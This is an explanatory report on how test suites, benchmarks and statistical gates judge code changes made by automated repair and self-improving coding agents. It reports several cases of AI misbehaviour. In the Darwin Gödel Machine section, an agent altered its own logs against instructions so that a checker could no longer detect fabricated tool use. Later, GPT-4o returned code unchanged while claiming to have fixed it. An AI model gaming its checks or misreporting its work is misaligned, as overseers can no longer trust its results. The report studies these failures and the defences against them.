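A test suite for a bug fix needs both kinds of test that Weimer and colleagues required. Programmers call them fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old program and pass on the new one, and pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both. When a repair changes 4-Parity from modulo 3 back to modulo 2, an input of two ones and two zeros gives a fail-to-pass test, and an input of four zeros gives a pass-to-pass test.

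The suite should also be run on the old program, because a test that already passed there can't show that the change fixed anything. Someone also has to check that the tests ran. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a coding agent that modifies itself, and a flaw that had to be fixed in how its test runs were judged. A run that crashed while collecting its tests counted as a pass because no test had failed.

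A pass/fail result is enough to accept or reject a patch, but a search over patches also has to rank the failing ones by how close they are to working. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* therefore defines a score with partial credit. Once a patch applies and the tests run, it gets 0.4 plus 0.6 times the share of fail-to-pass tests that it passes. The score is halved if the patch breaks a pass-to-pass test. A patch that passes half of the fail-to-pass tests and breaks nothing scores 0.7, while one that passes all of them but breaks a pass-to-pass test scores 0.5. The size of the regression penalty is a judgement, and it affects which patches the search favours.

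### Stages of rising difficulty

Running a full evaluation on every candidate can take a lot of computing, so many systems evaluate in stages. AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues describe it, first runs each new program on a small scale to filter out faulty ones. The user can also supply sets of test cases in order of difficulty, and a program moves on to the next set only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones.

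A quick first stage can save a lot of time. If it takes one minute per candidate and removes 90% of them, and the full evaluation takes an hour, testing 1,000 candidates takes 7,000 minutes. Running the full evaluation on every candidate would take 60,000 minutes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests new agents in stages, partly because its scores are noisy. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues first gave each new agent 10 tasks to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed got 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive got another 140, for a total of 200. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its measured rate has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. Ten tasks are therefore enough to detect that an agent can no longer edit files, but too few to rank two agents that still can.

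Each stage can also reject correct programs. If a correct program has a 95% chance of passing each of three stages, and the stages are independent, it has about an 86% chance of passing them all. This loss is usually acceptable when the search can generate more candidates, but it matters more when correct ones are rare.

### How a wrong change gets past the tests

The edit that turned modulo 2 into modulo 3 is wrong on most inputs, but not all of them:

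| Ones in the input | Number of inputs | Correct result | Result with modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two versions agree on 5 of the 16 inputs. If someone picks test inputs at random, with repeats allowed, the wrong version passes all *k* tests with probability (5/16)^*k*. That is about 10% for two tests, 0.3% for five, and less than 1 in 100,000 for ten.

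A fault that affects only one of the 16 inputs is much harder to find. A single random test misses it with probability 15/16, and ten random tests all miss it with probability (15/16)^10, or about 52%. Getting this below 5% would take 47 random tests. Testing all 16 inputs would find the fault with certainty, but most programs have far too many inputs for that. If a fault affects one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time.

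People don't usually choose test inputs at random, which can make their tests more or less likely to catch a fault. An experienced tester tries unusual inputs where faults are common, such as an empty list or a negative number. But the five inputs on which modulo 3 works are also the simplest, with at most one 1. Someone writing five quick tests might pick exactly these, and the wrong version would pass them all.

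### Coverage and mutation testing

Two common measures of a test suite's quality are coverage and the result of mutation testing. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Some tools count branches instead, which are the alternative paths a program can take at each decision.

Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test can't detect a fault in a line that never runs. *HarnessBank* (2026) applies this idea to an agent that modifies its own harness, the code around its language model. Each change must include the conditions under which it should take effect, and it emits a signal when it does. If the signal never appears, the system treats the change as inert. Without this check, a good score that came by chance could be attributed to a change that never ran.

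High coverage is much weaker evidence. The body of 4-Parity is a single line, so a test on four zeros gives 100% coverage, yet it passes whether the code uses modulo 2 or modulo 3. In the invoice function from earlier, a test in which a customer deletes their own invoice runs every line but doesn't show whether they could delete somebody else's.

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would notice a fault. Software makes many copies of a program that people believe is correct, plants a small fault in each copy, and runs the suite on all of them. The result is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail. For example, here are five faults in 4-Parity, with the five simple tests and then with one extra test on two ones and two zeros:

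| Planted fault | Five simple tests | With the extra test |
|---|---|---|
| `b4` left out of the sum | detected | detected |
| `b2` replaced by a second `b1` | detected | detected |
| `%` replaced by `//` (whole-number division) | detected | detected |
| 2 replaced by 3 | missed | detected |
| 2 replaced by 4 | missed | detected |

The simple suite detects three of the five faults, and with the extra test it detects all five. Coverage is 100% both with and without the extra test, so measuring coverage would have given no reason to add it.

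In this report, "mutation" can mean either a change that a search proposes or a fault introduced deliberately in mutation testing. Both can be the same edit, such as deleting a statement, but a search runs the tests to check whether the edit is an improvement, while mutation testing runs them to check whether they detect the fault. A mutation that passes every test is therefore a success for a search, but in mutation testing it usually reveals a gap in the suite.

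Some edits made in mutation testing, such as swapping `b1` and `b2` in the sum, don't change what the program does. No test can detect these, so people have to separate them from the faults that the suite missed. Running the whole suite on every copy also takes a lot of computing. And because the faults come from altering existing code, a good result is weak evidence that the suite would detect missing code, like the ownership check left out of the invoice function.

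### The chance that a passing change is correct

The earlier example, in which only about one accepted change in six was correct, is one case of a general formula. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are correct, *b* the share of correct proposals that pass the tests, and *a* the share of wrong proposals that pass. Out of *N* proposals, *Npb* are correct and pass, and *N*(1 − *p*)*a* are wrong and pass. The chance that a passing change is correct is therefore

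*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Suppose the suite passes 95% of correct changes and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the proposals are correct, the formula gives 0.285/(0.285 + 0.07), so about 80% of the changes that pass are correct. If only 1% of the proposals are correct, the formula gives 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.099), or about 9%, with the same suite. The table shows the result for other values, with *b* fixed at 95%.

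| Correct proposals | 10% of wrong ones pass | 1% pass | 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 49% |

A test suite that works well for a careful team can be inadequate as the only check in an automated search. A colleague's changes might usually be correct, so the tests only have to catch occasional mistakes. In a search that tries thousands of candidates on a hard problem, perhaps one in a hundred is correct. For nine in ten accepted changes to be correct, the suite could pass only about one in a thousand of the wrong ones.

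Stopping at the first change that passes, as the repair system of Weimer and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem. If 1% of proposals are correct and 10% of wrong ones pass, a search needs about nine candidates on average to find one that passes, but about 105 to find one that passes and is correct, so it will usually stop at a wrong one. If the generator can't produce a correct change, every change that passes is wrong, and a long enough search will still find one. Even if the suite passes only one wrong change in a thousand, a search of up to 3,000 such candidates has a 95% chance of accepting one.

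The value of *a* depends on both the suite and the kinds of mistakes the generator makes, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the suite. Most of the random edits that Brownlee and colleagues tried on JCodec didn't compile, and a suite easily rejects those. A language model's mistakes are more likely to be nearly correct and work on typical inputs. A suite that rejects 99% of random edits might therefore reject a much smaller share of a model's wrong edits. Only measurements on real patches can show how often accepted patches are wrong in practice.

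### When a search fits its tests

Wrong changes can also become more likely to pass during a search, because the search builds on candidates that did well on the tests. Some of these candidates are better programs, while others only suit the particular test inputs, and the search accumulates both kinds of improvement as it repeats this selection. The second kind is called overfitting, and it shows up when the final program runs on inputs the search didn't use.

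The programming-contest problems in EvoTrace come from AtCoder, which runs contests where programs earn a score instead of passing or failing. The searches used public test cases, but AtCoder judges the real contests on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues took the program with the best public score from each of 30 runs and compared it with the starting program on the private tests, using AtCoder's rating points.

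| Framework | Runs | Better on private tests | Worse by up to 200 points | Worse by more than 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Nine programs did better than the starting program, nine did worse, and 12 had the same rating. According to the main text, two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but in the table three are above that level: EvoX (3 of 8), OpenEvolve (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). EvoX's three losses were 1, 3 and 45 points. If the two small losses don't count, EvoX drops to 1 of 8, and two frameworks remain above 30%.

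The large losses are harder to dismiss, and the public scores did not indicate them. OpenEvolve's program lost 1,995 points on one problem. On another, ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 points while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606. Gradual tuning to the public inputs might not fully explain losses this large, since a program could also lose heavily by crashing or running out of time on some private inputs.

Each framework has fewer than ten runs, which is too few to rank them. Pelleriti and colleagues also found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did. On one problem, three of the four frameworks ended up with a worse program than they started with. Anyone planning a search might therefore learn more from checking how well the public tests represent the real task than from comparing search methods.

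### High scores without the intended result

Overfitting can happen even if every candidate is a real attempt at the task. Sometimes a generator instead finds a change that raises the score without doing the task. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking and describe a case from their own work.

*Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* describes agents whose language model sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a test runner, and made up the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine was run for 150 rounds with the goal of stopping this. A checking function looked for made-up tool use in each agent's logs on three programming tasks and gave the agent a score of up to 2. One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Against its instructions, it had changed what the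 logs recorded so that the check could no longer detect made-up tool use.

The agents couldn't see the checking function in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking happened more often when agents could see it, but they don't say how often. A single case with three tasks shows that objective hacking can happen and that the highest-scoring candidate in a search can be the wrong one, but it doesn't show how common the hacking is.

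The 30 AtCoder runs give some idea of how often a better score is misleading. In 21 of them, the program with the best public score was no better than the starting program on the private tests. That rate is high, though it probably overstates the problem a little, since a small real improvement may leave a rating unchanged. It also doesn't separate deliberate-looking tricks from ordinary overfitting, and the rate on other tasks could be very different.

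### Protecting the evaluator and holding tests back

The obvious defence against objective hacking is to prevent candidates from changing how they are scored. AlphaEvolve does this by keeping the `evaluate` function outside the editable region. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader protected layer that candidates can't rewrite or bypass. It includes the evaluator, access to the test data, the rule for accepting changes, and the record of how many tests the system has already used. A change to the evaluator itself needs a separate justification, because approval under the old rules doesn't cover it.

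The Darwin Gödel Machine case shows why protecting the evaluator's code isn't enough. The agent left the checking function intact but changed the logs that the function read, which the agent's own code produced. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that the candidate doesn't control. For instance, it's safer to have separate software record which tools ran than to rely on the agent's logs. Such independent evidence isn't always available, since most tests have to look at some output of the program they are testing.

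Held-out tests, which the generator never sees and nobody uses to select candidates, address overfitting and some kinds of objective hacking. The private AtCoder tests are one example. Zhang and colleagues used an entire benchmark this way, testing agents on SWE-bench after a search on Polyglot. The best agent from that search solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. This suggests that the search found some general improvements, though the gain was much smaller than from searching on SWE-bench directly.

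A held-out suite also changes the earlier calculation. Suppose that 9% of the changes that passed the first suite are correct, and that a second suite passes 95% of the correct changes and 10% of the wrong ones. About 48% of the changes that pass both would then be correct. But the second suite would probably pass more than 10% of the wrong changes, because those that survived the first suite are probably harder to detect than average, especially if the same people wrote both suites.

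Held-out tests lose their value when people use them repeatedly. If a team runs 20 searches and releases the program with the best held-out score, the tests have helped select that program, so its score is likely to be too high. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* uses the benchmark's own tests only once, to measure the finished patch. During the search, the agent relies on checks that don't use those tests.

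### Changes that win by luck

A fixed test of ordinary code usually gives the same result every time, but an agent that uses a language model behaves differently from run to run, so two identical copies can get different scores. If a system keeps any change that scores higher than the current version, it will sometimes keep a change that does nothing.

*Masked Erosion* (2026) calculates how often a system accepts a useless change. Let π be the chance that two identical agents tie. If they don't tie, each is equally likely to be ahead, so the system accepts the useless change with probability (1 − π)/2. With a 20% chance of a tie, that is 40%. A stricter rule splits the tasks into two halves and accepts a change only if it does at least as well on both halves and better on at least one. If the chance of a tie on each half is π′, this rule accepts a useless change with probability (1 + 2π′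 − 3π′²)/4, which is never more than one third. This is an improvement, but still far too high for a loop that runs hundreds of times.

Some useless changes are also harmful in ways the score doesn't measure. *Masked Erosion* is named for the loss of redundant safeguards in self-improving agents. If two parts of an agent prevent the same error, removing one may have no effect on the score, and a lucky result is then enough for the system to accept the removal. The error will only appear if a later change removes the other safeguard.

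A better comparison runs both versions on the same tasks and counts only the tasks that exactly one version solved. Suppose the new version alone solves eight tasks and the old version alone solves two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would happen 5.5% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. A split of nine to one or better would happen 1.1% of the time and would meet it. *HarnessBank* also compares versions on identical tasks, so neither version looks better only because its tasks were easier.

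Proposals written to fix a known problem can still make things worse. *VACE* (2026) describes a system that alternates between training a model and revising its harness in response to failures the system has observed. When the system compared 44 revisions with the previous version on separate validation tasks, 25 did better, 17 did worse and 2 tied. Without this check, those 17 revisions would have lowered the validation score. But some of the 25 may have done better by luck. If no revision had any effect, at least 25 of the 42 untied comparisons would still favor the revision about 14% of the time.

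### Gates that stay valid under repeated testing

If a system independently tests 40 useless changes at the 5% significance level, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. *PACE* (2026) argues that most self-modifying agents make this problem worse by reusing one small set of tasks in every round and keeping whatever looks better. An agent can then keep changing itself in response to noise, whether or not any real improvements exist. New tasks in every round would solve this, but agents rarely have enough of them. *PACE* instead proposes a statistical test that stays valid however many times the system checks the results.

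Wu and colleagues show how such a gate can work, using a kind of bet. The system starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on the same randomly chosen task. If only the new version succeeds, it multiplies the stake by, say, 1.5. If only the old version succeeds, it multiplies the stake by 0.5, and otherwise the stake stays the same. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The system can therefore check the stake after every task and accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of accepting a change that is no better.

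To cover a whole series of changes, Wu and colleagues divide a total error budget among the tests. With a budget of 5%, the *k*-th test gets 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The total never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. The required stake is one divided by the allowed error, so it rises from 40 for the first test to 2,200 for the tenth and 32,800 for the fortieth. In the simple bet above, a new version that never loses would need 10, 19 and 26 wins to reach these levels, so the standard becomes stricter fairly slowly.

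If the assumptions hold, the chance of accepting even one change that isn't an improvement is at most 5% over the entire search. The assumptions include fixing the candidate before testing it, drawing new random tasks for each test, and counting failed and interrupted tests against the budget. A system that resets its count after a restart would lose the guarantee.

Wu and colleagues tested several rules on a numerical problem where they knew the true quality of every setting. The loosest rule accepted any change that looked better on eight tasks. They simulated 2,000 searches of 40 rounds each, and at one of the two accuracy levels they tried, 76.5% of these searches accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. This figure includes changes with no effect, so fewer searches will have accepted a harmful one. They also tried their gate in a short image-classification experiment,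 where it accepted the first candidate and rejected the second. The procedure can therefore run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to show whether its error rate is as low as promised.

The main obstacle to a gate like this is the number of tasks it needs. For one simple version of the test, Wu and colleagues give a number that is always sufficient. With an allowed error of 2.5% and an 80% chance of accepting a real improvement, that number is about 8,100 tasks for a gain of five percentage points and about 510 for a gain of 20 points. Better tests can use fewer tasks, but even the largest stage in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search used only 200, and that run took about two weeks. With so few tasks, a strict gate would reject many small but real improvements.

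*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* builds on the same approach and ran into this problem, leaving the gate out of its live coding experiments because the gate took too long to run. According to the paper, nobody has proved the gate safe when an agent generates its own proposals and each accepted change affects the conditions of later tests. One natural-looking way to divide the error budget over an unlimited series of tests would also use about 1.69 times the budget.

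A related risk is that a series of updates can gradually lower quality even though each one looks acceptable next to the version before it. Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues with earlier work on this problem in medical prediction models. Wu and colleagues' gate requires evidence of improvement. The gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* can allow small losses, so a long series of changes might slowly make the agent worse.

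Statistical gates also can't correct a bad measure. They reduce the risk of accepting a change because of lucky results, but the guarantee applies only to the chosen score and pool of tasks. If the agent from the hallucination experiment had gone through such a gate, its perfect score would have looked like excellent evidence. When a suite's tests are deterministic, repeating them adds no evidence, because a wrong patch that passes once will keep passing until someone adds a test that it fails.

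## How often are changes that pass the tests still wrong or unacceptable?

Tests can't distinguish a wrong patch that passes them from a correct one, so researchers have to use other means to measure how common such patches are. Two groups did this in 2015 for repair tools that predate language models. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined patches from GenProg, the repair system of Weimer and colleagues, and from two similar tools. Earlier papers credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found a correct patch for only 2. For 37 of the 55, the patches didn't give the right output on the test inputs, because some test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 amounted to deleting functionality,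 as in the divisor program described earlier. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3. When they reran GenProg's failed cases with stronger tests, it found no patches, which suggests that it was mostly unable to produce correct ones. They also checked 11 defects from the first GenProg papers and found only two correct patches, both for example programs of under 30 lines. Most of the ten early repairs mentioned at the start were therefore probably wrong.

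Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same problem with held-out tests. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for a beginners' course. Each assignment had one test suite from the instructor and another that software had generated from a correct solution. GenProg and a similar tool searched for repairs using the instructor's tests. The median repair passed all the instructor's tests but only 75% of the held-out ones. Programs that already passed most of their tests were more likely to be worse than better after repair. The students' own fixes overfitted to the instructor's tests about as much, so the problem isn't limited to automated tools.

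### Grading by a project's own tests

Most of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that the developers resolved with a pull request. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs tests from the developers' pull request. At least one of these is a fail-to-pass test, and most tasks also have pass-to-pass tests.

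Many researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after engineers screened out tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. When the research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it deletes each project's later history from the model's environment, because the model could otherwise look up the human fix (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

The model never sees the tests, so passing them should be stronger evidence that a patch is correct than it was for GenProg. But the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, which they had already seen. Other patches can go wrong in ways that the developers had no reason to test for.

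### Generating tests that separate two patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches that three coding agents wrote and the SWE-bench Verified grader accepted. The grader runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the human patch passed. One agent's patch changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data, and it failed a test of the matching decoding function in a file that the grader had skipped.

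Running more of the existing tests can't find faults that none of them cover. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which generates new tests to show where an agent's patch and the human patch behave differently:

1. Software runs the project's tests and records which functions call each other. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to code changed by either patch, starting with those closest to the change.
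2. For each function, a language model (GPT-4o mini) receives both patches and the surrounding code. It reasons about how the patches differ and writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. It makes ten attempts.
3. If some tests fail with both patches, the model gets up to two chances to correct them.
4. Software runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

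An issue in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, shows what such a test can find. SymPy raises an error when a user tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates. When users turned off automatic evaluation, it also raised the error for ordinary points such as (1, 2), because the function that extracts the imaginary part returned an expression that Python treats as true. With the human patch, SymPy raises the error only when it can determine that the imaginary part isn't zero.

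The agent's patch moves the faulty check, unchanged, into a new `if evaluate:` block, so SymPy skips it whenever evaluation is off. This removes the false error, but SymPy then also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. The grader's tests didn't include such a point. PatchDiff generated a test that did, and only the human patch raised the error.

PatchDiff found differences in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference isn't always a fault, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand.

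| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 solved the issue but broke something else, and 6 solved only part of it. Running all of the project's existing tests would have caught 11 of the 22.

The undecided cases are the largest group because the issues often didn't specify the behaviour that differed. In one, users of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save a figure object to a file because its canvas can't be saved. Both patches leave the canvas out of the saved file. After loading, the human version makes it available again, while the agent's version leaves it empty. It isn't clear from the issue which behaviour the users wanted, so a reviewer would have to ask them.

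If the 22 wrong patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 failed the project's full test suite, although PatchDiff found no difference. Together, these make up about 11% of all the passing patches, and counting them as failures lowers the agents' average score by 6.4 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). The 11% is better read as a minimum, because every undecided patch is counted as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%. Even that figure leaves out faults that neither PatchDiff nor the existing tests exposed.

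In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, the agent changed some behaviour that the human patch left alone, while only 4 lacked a change the human patch made. Of the 22 wrong patches, 8 were wrong because of faulty extra changes.

PatchDiff needs a trusted human patch for comparison, so it is useful for checking a benchmark but can't directly check a new change that has no such patch. Wang and colleagues also ran two existing test generators on 133 of the patches. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found differences for 56. This is weak evidence that PatchDiff is better, since one generator produced tests for only 3 patches and the other for only 40.

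### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into it, may refuse a patch even if it behaves correctly. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written for 95 tasks. All but 31 had passed the automatic grader.

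The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and weren't told who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also estimated how close each patch was to something they could merge.

Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR takes this as a sign that the final decision is partly subjective.

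The models passed the grader on about 56% of the tasks on average, while the maintainers would have merged patches for about 21%, a gap of 35 points. METR divided the maintainers' figure by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. This raises the figure to a little over 30% and narrows the gap to 24 points. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed.

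The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. If the true acceptance rate for such patches were 55% or 81%, roughly the lowest and highest rates consistent with the sample, the adjusted gap would be about 18 or 30 points. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than METR's margin suggests, but there is little doubt that it exists. METR also found a gap in each of the three projects, and got similar results when it counted a patch as good enough if a maintainer thought it was over 80% of the way to being acceptable.

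The maintainers chose from three main reasons for refusing a patch:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue properly or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** it causes problems elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** it is too long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

The reasons for rejecting patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests now passed and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models'.

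Maintainers may refuse a patch for poor style even when it does exactly what the issue asked, so the half they refused is not the share of patches that were wrong. This partly explains why METR's figure is so much higher than the 11% from PatchDiff, which covers only faulty behaviour. But poor quality is still a problem, since somebody has to maintain the code later.

METR doesn't interpret its results as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. The merged human patches had already been through this process. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

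The review was also unrealistic in some ways. The maintainers worked without continuous integration (the automatic checks that normally run on each pull request), though METR told them the patches had passed tests. The issues were old, and maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. The human fixes for these tasks changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not hold for larger changes.

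METR also estimated that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a much larger margin of error, if only the models that led the field at release are included. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and METR warns that newer models may do better or worse.

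### When no test covers the fix

Every SWE-bench task has at least one test that fails before the fix, but developers in ordinary projects often fix a bug without adding a test for it. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a missing test can matter. The study used 212 past commits from eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Of these commits, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. Each changed a single function, and the median bug fix was four lines long.

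Three models each received the original file and the commit message and had one attempt at writing the change. Chong and colleagues compiled the resulting code, ran a static analyser (a program that looks for likely errors without running the code), and then ran the test suites of the seven projects that had them. Two PhD students then compared every change with the human version and traced what it would do on relevant inputs, such as one that had triggered the bug.

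GPT-4o did best. It passed 124 of the 143 test runs (87%), but the inspection found only 69 of its 212 changes (33%) correct.

| Result of the inspection, GPT-4o | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct, identical to the human version | 20 |
| Correct, but different | 49 |
| Wrong solution | 76 |
| Doesn't compile, because it uses names that don't exist | 29 |
| Changes nothing | 15 |
| Fixes the fault in only some of the necessary places | 14 |
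| Deletes unrelated code | 9 |

These two percentages cover different sets of changes, so they don't give the share of passing changes that were wrong, but the results for each project give a minimum. In FFmpeg, 56 changes passed the tests, but the inspection found only 10 correct ones in the whole project, so at least 46 of the passing changes were wrong. Adding these minimums for all seven projects gives at least 69 wrong changes out of 124, or 56%.

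FFmpeg accounts for most of that. The inspection lists 18 FFmpeg changes as failing to compile, but the test results show no compile errors. The 19 FFmpeg changes without a test run could explain the difference. Without FFmpeg, the minimum is 23 out of 68, or about a third.

The "changes nothing" row shows how such high pass rates are possible. If no test covers the bug, the old program passes the whole suite, and so does a patch that leaves it unchanged. A function in Collections-C, a library of data structures, could crash on a missing key. GPT-4o returned the function unchanged and claimed to have fixed it. In the JSON library jansson, the program built an error message from text whose memory it had already released. The human fix built the message before releasing the memory, while all three models left the bug in place.

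Deletions were easier to catch. When GPT-4o removed three unrelated cases from a function in the parser generator packcc, the tests failed because they covered the existing behaviour.

These rates are weak evidence about current coding agents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two models, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, were small enough to run on a laptop. None could run the code or receive error messages. Missing tests are a problem with any model, though.

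Chong and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o did worse on commits made after its training data ended, which would mean that it partly relied on memory. In FFmpeg, the only project where they made this comparison, it got 7 of 45 earlier commits right and 3 of 30 later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Correct changes that fail the tests

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had tests or descriptions flawed enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

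In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution might not share. One task was to make a tool in the pylint project read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue describing the task. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any of those tests can run.

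In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three problems with the same function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The flawed tasks that OpenAI found in its audit make up about 16% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the tasks it didn't audit may also have flaws. Epoch AI, which had estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

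A model may also pass one of these tasks because it remembers details of the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. Its training data had apparently included information about the real fix. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their human-written fixes from memory. The tests for these tasks are no longer properly held out, because a model can meet their requirements using what it remembers, without having seen them.

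OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, which put the number of broken tasks at 249.

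The 30% includes tasks whose tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, as well as tasks with strict tests or unclear or misleading descriptions, so it isn't purely a rate of false rejection. The engineers considered weak tests the most common problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the figure from the agent-led review was 4.1%. The same benchmark therefore rejects some correct patches and accepts some wrong ones. These errors can partly cancel out in a model's overall score, but that doesn't help someone judging a particular patch.

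OpenAI has a commercial interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests. Still, the examples are easy to check. In the second audit, OpenAI also contradicted its own earlier advice and cast doubt on SWE-bench Pro scores, which had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% for the best models in eight months.

### Why the estimates of false rejection differ

METR also looked for correct patches that fail the tests and found very few. It had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the SWE-bench Verified grader had rejected. A maintainer would have accepted a patch for only one of the 27 issues. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 19%, but even 19% is far below 59.4%.

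The two figures measure different things, however. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether they had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. A wrong patch for a task with unfair tests would count towards OpenAI's figure but not METR's. METR also required more than correct behaviour. The maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches, so they may also have turned down some patches that failed the tests but worked and needed only tidying up.

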